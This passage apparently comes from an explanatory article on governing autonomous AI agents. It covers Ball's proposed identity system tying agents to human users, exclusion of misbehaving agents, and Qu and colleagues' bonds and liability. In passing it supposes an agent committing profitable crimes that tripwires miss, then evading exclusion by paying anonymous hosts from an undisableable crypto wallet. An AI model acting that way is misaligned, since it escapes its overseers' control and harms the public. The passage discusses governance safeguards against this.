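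Ball's system would link an agent to its human user, if it has one. It would preserve anonymous speech for people but not anonymous access to large amounts of computing power. He would also bar ownerless agents by default from certain activities, such as buying houses or operating construction machinery.

This approach doesn't require anyone to list misdeeds in advance, because people judge an agent by what it has done. It could therefore respond to profitable wrongdoing that every tripwire had missed. It could also give an agent a reason to behave well, if the agent would lose more from exclusion than it gained from the crime. Qu and colleagues suggest going further by requiring an agent to carry insurance or post a bond, and by keeping its human backers liable if they left out required safeguards.

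Exclusion comes only after somebody has detected the first offence and traced it to the right agent. Authorities can ask a bank or an exchange to freeze money, but Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the ledger level. An agent that still had its savings could keep paying any host that didn't ask who it was.

Nobody has built such a system. Ball doubts that the US government could lead the work, given its record and the public's distrust of national identity schemes. He thinks a company or charity that doesn't exist yet may build it. A deployer can write an expiry date today without anyone else's cooperation.
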